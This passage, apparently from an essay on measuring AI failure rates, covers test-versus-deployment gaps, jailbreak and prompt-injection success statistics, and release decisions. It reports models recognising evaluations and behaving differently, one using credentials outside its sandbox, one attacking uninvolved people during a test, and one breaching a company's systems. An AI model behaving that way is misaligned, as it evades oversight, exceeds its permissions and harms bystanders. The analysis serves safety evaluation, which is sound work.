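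A moderate amount of extra testing fixes this. Suppose any one type could be up to ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests of type 3 lowers the worst case to about 0.23%. Adding 300 tests of every type, which increases the original total by half, brings it back to 0.1%. This works because the engineers have a complete list of the types. If a type were missing from the list, it would have no tests, and extra tests of the others couldn't make up for that.

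Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, rescaled a reliability bound by how often each segment of a program's code runs, which avoids listing types of input. The approach is unlikely to help with neural networks, which run much the same code whatever the input.

### Old conversations and new uses

Nobody has a complete list of what people do with chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well an outdated mix of uses predicts real violation rates. They had five recent OpenAI models answer the old WildChat conversations, and 95% of the resulting predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

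The errors were much larger where the old conversations hardly covered the new uses. Six of the 19 categories mainly concern work with tools or long tasks, such as promising to carry on in the background or misreporting what the model has finished. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Still, the old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though it is one of those six categories and no model behaved that way when people wrote the conversations.

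### Tests built to be hard

The difficult conversations in OpenAI's system cards are an extreme case of mismatch. GPT-5.5 had a harassment rate of 17.8% on them. OpenAI calls these sets Production Benchmarks in its 2025 cards, and Williams and colleagues call them Challenging Prompts. They are called "production" because the prompts come from real ChatGPT traffic, but OpenAI selected ones that had already made a model misbehave.

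The limit for a different mix of inputs is useless here because the selected prompts resemble only a very small share of ordinary traffic, so u is close to 100%. OpenAI estimated that harassment violations occurred in 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic. If every one of those violations came from a prompt like the difficult ones, and GPT-5.5 failed on such prompts 17.8% of the time, those prompts would make up about 0.3% of turns. Nobody could have worked out that share from the difficult set, and the 17.8% can't be converted into a violation rate for ordinary traffic without it.

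The set is useful for tracking progress because, if the prompts and the judge stay the same, a change in the score comes from the model or from chance. But choosing prompts that an older model failed favours newer models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of ordinary traffic, and half of their failures are on the same prompts. A set built from the old model's failures gives the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 50%. The new model seems twice as safe, though both fail equally often on ordinary traffic, because the set contains none of the prompts on which only the new model fails. OpenAI could add those prompts, but then the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. So a better score on such a set mainly shows that the developer has fixed known faults.

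Williams and colleagues tried to convert these scores into frequencies. For each category, they fitted a line to earlier models' scores and violation rates in real use, both on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Replaying conversations gave better forecasts than this method. The conversion also needs several past models' rates in real use, which outsiders don't have.

Rankings of models can hold up better than rates when two sets of inputs differ greatly. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat results for 11 models from several companies with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll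 also suggest that common faults, such as poor judgement about refusals, drive much of Petri's overall score. Both tests may therefore be measuring general quality, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, grades chatbots by their violation rates. To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a chatbot must violate the benchmark's rules in fewer than 0.1% of its responses to about 12,000 hidden prompts. People wrote these prompts to draw out hazardous answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Most users ask for nothing hazardous, so the grade doesn't measure how often the chatbot violates the rules in ordinary use.

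Suppose prompts like AILuminate's make up 1% of a company's traffic. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.1% on them would produce one such violation per 100,000 responses overall. The benchmark gives no information about the other 99% of traffic. Violations are plausibly rarer there, but that claim needs its own evidence, because a chatbot can give bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question.

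Even for the kind of prompt used in the test, the grade is less precise than it looks. It allows at most 11 violations on 12,000 prompts, and with 11 violations the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate is 0.046% to 0.164%. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000 would record about 12 violations for a perfect chatbot, enough to miss the grade. The lower grades depend less on how hard the prompts are, because they compare a chatbot with a reference system on the same prompts. "Very Good", for example, requires fewer than half as many violations as the reference.

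### Models that can tell a test from real use

A language model's input is the whole conversation, including anything that makes the conversation look artificial. Two requests for the same dangerous information are therefore different inputs if only one reads like an exam question. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. The tests included scenarios designed to catch scheming and cheating, as well as ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks. In every group of tests, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.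 Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

These figures imply that B is at least 86. The detector classed about 94.6% of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1% of the test transcripts, so conversations that pass as real are at least 86 times as common in real use as in the tests, whatever their topic. Even if B is exactly 86, a tested violation rate of 1% shows only that the rate in real use is at most 86%. This is only a rough guide to the inputs, because the transcripts include the model's answers. For the groups in which the detector recognised every test, the data give no upper limit on B.

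A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested otherwise, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's chain of thought. Statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of conversations in the two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. When they replayed real conversations instead, the rates on all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

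### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion does not bias the measured rate. But nobody can assume this, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For instance, an agent might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and bypass a restriction it would respect in real use.

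An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true objective or a false one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

Adding a single sentence made a model look much safer in a smaller experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most revealing in an earlier experiment.

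The two results may be less contradictory than they seem. A line that mentions agent behaviour tells the model both that it is being tested and what the test measures, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the objective made the difference. But the studies used different models, and Fable 5.2 may react more strongly. Either way, a tester can't correct a measured rate by a standard factor, since even the direction of the error varies.

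### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026).

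Suppose, for illustration, that the model was equally suspicious in the sandbox tests, so that it was unsuspecting in 4% of the scenarios. If it never suspected a test in real use, unsuspecting cases would be 25 times as common there, and the violation rate in comparable situations could be at most 25 × 3.1%, or about 78%. It would be that high only if every violation in the tests had happened in the unsuspecting 4%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1%.

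Separating the runs behind the 3.1% by whether the model suspected a test would narrow that range, although the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways too. Changing the suspicion itself is a better experiment. Anthropic did this with an earlier Claude model by suppressing an internal representation of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of this effect. The card does report that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse.

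The 3.1% also depends on how tempting the scenarios are and what instructions the model gets. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what is apparently the same test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a gap in it and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these cases but go on to misbehave far less often, so the reported rate could differ several-fold depending on which of the two counts as a violation. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

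To turn 3.1% into a frequency, a company would need to know what share of its own tasks resemble Siren's. If one task in 1,000 ran in a sandbox with such a gap, and the model behaved as it did in the test, there would be about 31 violations per million tasks, plus any violations in the other tasks.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is still informative, because greater suspicion could explain some of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but probably not most of it. If the audit figures apply to the sandbox test, the share of cases in which awareness shaped a choice was about 8 percentage points higher for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5.1. That difference can explain only a small part of the 36-point fall, unless Mythos 5 was much less aware than Mythos 5.1.

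Violations are strong evidence too, even if the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A result with no violations deserves less weight if the model was suspicious, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

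OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness and external validity, which is whether a test result carries over to real use. It covers both under static evals, the fixed sets of test cases that measure known risks. OpenAI also monitors models during training and deployment, replays real conversations, and runs audits in which testers look for misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen add that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. A developer can measure that gap only for models already in service, so applying the measurement to the next model assumes that the new one reacts to tests in the same way, which was not true of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

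## Failure rates when someone chooses inputs to cause failure

Converting a violation rate from one mix of inputs to another assumes that nobody picks inputs to make the system fail, but an attacker does. If one prompt in a billion gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot, the violation rate may be tiny for ordinary users, but it is 100% for an attacker who knows that prompt. Forecasting the worst prompt among many ordinary ones doesn't help much either, because the attacker's prompts come from a different distribution.

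An attacker has to spend time and money finding a prompt that causes a violation. If one prompt in a billion does, an attacker who draws prompts at random from ordinary traffic will need a billion tries on average. But attackers can start with prompts that worked on other models and learn from their failed attempts, so they may need far fewer. Unless a proof rules out failing inputs, a system's security against an attacker depends on how much effort it takes to find one, and the violation rate indicates that effort only for an attacker who guesses at random.

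### How one discovery spreads

Once someone has found a failing prompt, it can become much more common. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one conversation in a billion contains the prompt, which causes about one violation every ten days. If someone posts the prompt on a forum and 10,000 people a day try it, the service has 10,000 violations a day. The prompt's share of traffic has risen 100,000-fold, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The total damage depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the prompt, which a violation rate calculated before release doesn't measure.

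Blocking the exact wording of an attack prompt may not stop the method behind it. Working for the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared models' defences in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They took most of their attack methods from papers, public code and online communities, but adapted them because developers patch widely circulated prompts. The underlying methods often still worked.

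An attacker can also spread a failure without anyone else's help through prompt injection, an attack that reaches an agent through the emails or web pages it reads. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Anthropic therefore rates the severity of a jailbreak partly by how easily an attacker could obtain it and how many different tasks it works on.

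### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers who play the attacker usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate is an estimate and that testers often fail to say what it estimates. They define the underlying quantity with a threat model, which has three parts:

- the success criterion, which says which answers count as harmful;
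- the goal distribution, which says what harmful requests attackers make and how often;
- the conditions, which include the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

A tester can't observe the first two parts directly, so in practice a judge stands in for the success criterion and a list of prompts for the goal distribution.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading because most published rates give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times and gets at least one answer to 80 of the requests, the published rate is 80%, even if only 100 of the 5,000 attempts (2%) worked.

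Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if the comparison meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

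A well-known study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge, while the older method got one answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

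### A hundred tries per prompt

Two systems with the same violation rate can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose each fails on 1% of single tries. System A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while system B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Tries per prompt | Prompts broken in system A | Prompts broken in system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
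| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

In general, if p(x) is the elicitation probability of prompt x, the share of prompts broken after k independent tries is

the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k over prompts x drawn from D.

If a system fails on 1% of single tries, between 1% and 63% of its prompts will fail at least once in 100 tries each. The figure is 1% if the same prompts fail every time, and 63% if every prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each try. The single-try rate doesn't show where in that range a system falls.

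System B looks safer in the table, and it is safer against someone who needs an answer to one particular request. But an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer needs an average of 100 tries to get the first one from either system. After that, B is less safe, because its failing prompt works every time for anyone who copies it, while each further success against A takes another 100 tries on average.

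Chouldechova and colleagues showed that real models have some of A's weakness. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, using 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, and collected 49 answers per request at each setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Added randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A request with a 2% chance per try succeeds at least once in 49 tries about 63% of the time.

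Repetition can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, and the best of them succeeded on 88% of requests to one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the plain requests 50 times each and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods in the earlier study scored below 60%. They recommend that anyone who presents a new jailbreak show that it beats plain repetition.

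### Published rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, as in system A, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual rate was close to this prediction for ten attempts but far below it for 100, which shows that some of the model's defences were much harder to break than others.

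Anthropic's September 2026 card gives results for newer models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer reached 9.2% at 15 attempts. For all three Claude models, the rate at 15 attempts was roughly ten to twelve times the rate at one, so it was still rising almost in proportion to the number of attempts. An attacker who made more attempts would probably succeed more often than the last column shows.

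How testers count successes can change which model looks safer. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts against each model in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18%), so Fable 5.1 looks safer by that count. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 came in the same one, so Opus 5 looks safer if testers count the scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. Anthropic considers the difference in attempts too small to distinguish from chance, and the same is surely true of the difference in scenarios.

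The attacker's skill matters even more. Gray Swan tested coding agents with two versions of its automated attacker, using the same 40 scenarios and 200 attempts in each. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, and the second, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Against Fable 5.1 the rates were 9.26% and 56.87%, so the ranking of the two models also reversed. (Every success against Fable 5.1 in these two tests went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when certain safeguards block a request. The rates therefore describe the product more than the new model.)

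Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for testing. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and every attempt increases the chance that someone notices them. Still, a better attacker can raise the failure rate from 2.68% to 90.93%, so the rate doesn't depend on Opus 5 alone.

A safeguard can also stop most attempts without stopping a persistent attacker. When Anthropic added a filter that checks incoming material for injected instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter is much more valuable if the developer can detect and block an attacker after a few failures.

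The failure rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time.

When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how prompt injection success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks. A reader can't tell from one score whether a model is more like system A or system B.

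### Judges and prompts that distort the comparison

Two tests that use the same number of attempts can still give wrong results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when a keyword search judged the answers and 2.7% when a language model with detailed scoring instructions judged them. Keyword searches typically check for stock phrases of refusal, so they can count a useless or confused answer as a success. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods.

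Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems:

| | First system | Second system |
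|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The choice of judge can change which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Developers and researchers should therefore report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

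The test prompts can also represent the goal distribution poorly. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In that study, jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models in the category of political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. They judged that it arguably would for seven and would not for two, so much of what the study counted as successful attacks was ordinary help.

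### The cost of finding a failure

An attack success rate at a fixed number of attempts can hide large differences in effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes two models, one that fails on the first attempt and another that fails only on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. The paper proposes measuring the attacker's computing effort instead, so that testers can compare very different attacks on one scale. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) keeps the success rate but gives less credit for successes that took more steps. The resulting score helps with ranking, but it is neither a probability nor a cost, so a company can't use it to work out what an attacker would have to spend.

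*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure:

cost per success = average effort per goal / attack success rate.

If an attacker uses an average of 50 queries on each request and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success takes an average of 250 queries. Dividing this by the average for the same model without its defences shows how much the defences add. If an attacker needs ten queries per success on the undefended model, the defences multiply the number of queries needed by 25.

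The number of queries needed per success also depends on the attacker's strategy. An attacker who tries each prompt up to 100 times, moving on after a success, needs 100 queries per success against system A and about 9,900 against system B. The number is higher for B because the attacker wastes 100 queries on every prompt that can never work. An attacker who tries each of B's prompts only once needs just 100 queries per success. The measured number is therefore an upper limit on what the best attacker would need, since a better strategy may take fewer queries.

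Timm and colleagues measured cost in dollars. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and hacking. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
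|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert ones. The experts hadn't tailored their combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

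The zeros are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were harder to break, but they aren't good evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the 3/n bound still allows a true success rate of up to 0.3%, so 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could have worked. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They say their costs are useful for comparing models but aren't actual prices, because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

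Their judge probably also undercounted successes. In a preliminary check against human labels, it missed 21 of 61 successful attacks in biology, or 34%. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 66%, below the 75% threshold. This weakens the finding that none of the expert combinations was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although the same judge had recorded ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3.

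Evaluators can also measure the difficulty of causing a failure by recording how long skilled people take. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. But the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest ChatGPT.

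A single figure for a whole model can hide its weakest area. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), reports that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The talk attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. A developer can therefore make a model much harder to misuse in one field without making it harder to misuse in others.

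A long run of failed attacks is only weak evidence that a better attacker would fail. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, makes this point about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. Even if all 6,000 were independent, the 3/n bound would limit the success rate to 0.05%, and only for attackers like the ones who took part. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

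### An opponent who cannot aim precisely

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies a setting between the average case and the worst case. An opponent chooses a distribution, and the input is then drawn at random from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution, where σ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If σ is 1, the opponent has to use the uniform distribution. A smaller σ lets the opponent concentrate the distribution on a smaller set of inputs.

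*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) writes this limit as a condition on every set of inputs A. If U(A) is the set's share of the input space and μ(A) is the probability that the opponent's input falls in it, then

μ(A) ≤ U(A)/σ.

Now let A be the set of all failing inputs, so that U(A) is the volume-based rate p. The condition gives

violation rate ≤ p/σ.

This is the density-ratio bound with B equal to 1/σ. It holds for every opponent who obeys the limit, even one who adapts to the system's earlier outputs, because the limit applies again at each step. If p is one in a million and σ is one in 1,000, each step has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a violation. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is at most 10%.

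Noise can impose such a limit. Suppose a saboteur controls the warehouse vehicle's speed and the lights, but random disturbances spread the resulting inputs evenly over a range 0.1 wide on each scale. The inputs then fall in a square with an area of 0.01, so σ is 0.01. The controller's unsafe region covers 4.2% of all inputs, so the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. The saboteur can cause a failure every time, because the square fits inside the unsafe triangle. But if retraining shrank the unsafe region to 0.01% of all inputs, the saboteur would succeed at most 1% of the time. In this case the volume-based rate limits what an opponent can do, even though it is a poor forecast of ordinary use.

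The mathematics also works if ordinary traffic replaces the uniform distribution, but an attacker can easily break the assumption. Typed prompts have no noise added to them, so an attacker can send the same text as often as the service allows. In the earlier example of 10^250 possible 50-token prompts, an attacker who always sends the same one has a σ of 10^−250, which makes the bound useless for any chatbot that fails on even one of them.

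Sharing has a similar effect when ordinary traffic is the starting point. In the earlier example, the failing prompt appeared in one conversation in a billion before the forum post and was 100,000 times as common afterwards. A developer who had assumed that no prompt could become more than 1,000 times as common would have predicted at most 100 violations a day, but there were 10,000.

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data may not have to search for a failure, because they can plant one that only a secret trigger sets off. Research by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that such tampering may be easier than people had believed.

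## What each kind of claim supports in a deployment decision

Whether a violation rate is low enough for release depends on who chooses the inputs and how much harm one violation does. A company can apologise for a rude answer and fix the cause, but it can't take back instructions for an attack once someone has copied them.

| Claim | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-weighted rate | Release to ordinary users, when violations are common enough to measure and people can recover from them | Release where attackers choose the inputs, or where one rare violation would be a disaster |
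| Worst-case guarantee | Use where an opponent can choose any input in the stated set | Use on inputs outside the set, or claims about harms that the proven rule leaves out |
| Measured cost of attack | Reliance on a safeguard against attackers with about the same skill and budget as the testers | Claims about better attackers, or about people who copy an attack that someone else has published |
| Volume-based rate | Comparing versions of a small controller during development | Release, unless the rate is provably zero or inputs really do arrive uniformly |
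| Rate on hard prompts | Checking whether a developer has fixed known faults | Forecasts of how often users will meet a violation |

Many decisions need more than one of these claims. For example, the braking proof for the warehouse vehicle depends on a speed limiter, so the owner also needs to know how often the limiter fails.

### One release decision

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind an assistant that handles 100 million conversations a day. The new model is much better at programming, which also makes it better at breaking into computers. Two of the company's rules are that the assistant must not say it has set a reminder when it hasn't, and must not give anyone working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network.

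The company replays 3 million recent conversations with the new model and finds no violation of either rule. If we assume for simplicity that the judge makes no mistakes, each violation rate is at most one in a million by the 3/n bound. That still allows up to 100 violations of each rule a day.

To compare the two harms, the company multiplies rate, volume and severity. A missed reminder costs a user about $10 on average, so the largest loss that fits the test result is

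0.000001 × 100,000,000 × $10 = $1,000 a day.

The old model makes this mistake in five conversations per million, or 500 times a day. Even at the top of its estimated range, the new model would make it a fifth as often, and the company can afford to compensate everyone affected. Considering reminders alone, the company should release the new model.

For the hospital rule, suppose that one set of instructions in 1,000 leads to an attack and that an attack costs $1 billion on average. The expected cost is then $1 million per violation, and the same calculation gives $100 million a day, which corresponds to about one attack every ten days. The true rate may well be zero, but a company that released the model on this evidence would be relying on luck.

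An average cost also understates the difference between the harms. The company could pay for missed reminders indefinitely, but an attack on a hospital can kill people, so the company limits how often such attacks may happen, say to one a century. That limit allows ten violations a year, or one in 3.65 billion conversations. To show by testing that the assistant meets it, the company would need nearly 11 billion conversations without a violation, about 110 days of the assistant's entire traffic.

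Even that test would sample last month's users, few of whom were trying to attack a hospital. So the company hires a red team, which needs an average of 2,000 attempts to get one usable set of instructions. If attackers make 2,000 attempts a day in total, they will succeed about once a day, or in one conversation in 100 million. A replay of 3 million conversations has a 97% chance of missing violations that rare. The replay could therefore find no violations even if there were 365 a year, more than 36 times the limit.

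### What access limits, staged release and monitoring change

The company can lower that number without changing the model.

| Release plan | Sets of instructions given out per year |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with no further safeguards | 365 |
| Vetted organisations only, if attempts fall to 20 a day | 3.7 |
| Everyone, with a filter that stops 99% of the answers that would otherwise get out | 3.7 |
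| Everyone, with the same filter, if it stops only half of those answers | 183 |

Access limits work by changing the input distribution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the example, vetting keeps violations below the limit of ten a year only if the guess of 20 attempts a day is about right. With 60 attempts a day, perhaps from stolen accounts, there would be 11 violations a year.

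The two filter rows differ because of how the company measured the filter. A filter may stop 99% of all harmful answers in a test but do much worse on the ones produced by successful attacks, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model may also get that answer past the filter. So the red team has to attack the model and the filter together.

Staged release limits the damage while the company collects evidence. Suppose 1% of users get the new model first. After 30 days and 30 million conversations without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate in ordinary use falls to one in 10 million. Proving the hospital limit at that pace would take 30 years. If attempts also fall to 1% of their full-release level, there is still about a 26% chance that the model gives out at least one usable set of instructions during the month, and attackers can open many accounts to get into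 the trial. A trial is therefore good at exposing faults like the missed reminders, which show up quickly and do little damage, but it can't show that the hacking risk is low enough for full release.

How much monitoring helps depends on its speed. After an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. Half an hour may be soon enough to warn someone about a missing reminder, but by then an attacker has the instructions. The company can still close the account and warn hospitals, which may make an attack less likely to succeed. Monitoring also has to be running, and OpenAI had not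 been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On these figures, the company could give the full model to vetted organisations now. Everyone else would keep the old one until the red team had tested the new model with its filter. The good result for reminders doesn't change this, because a release has to be acceptable for every serious harm.

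### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries use agreed scales for this kind of decision. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve to cut off the fuel when a boiler's pressure gets too high.

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous use) |
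|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
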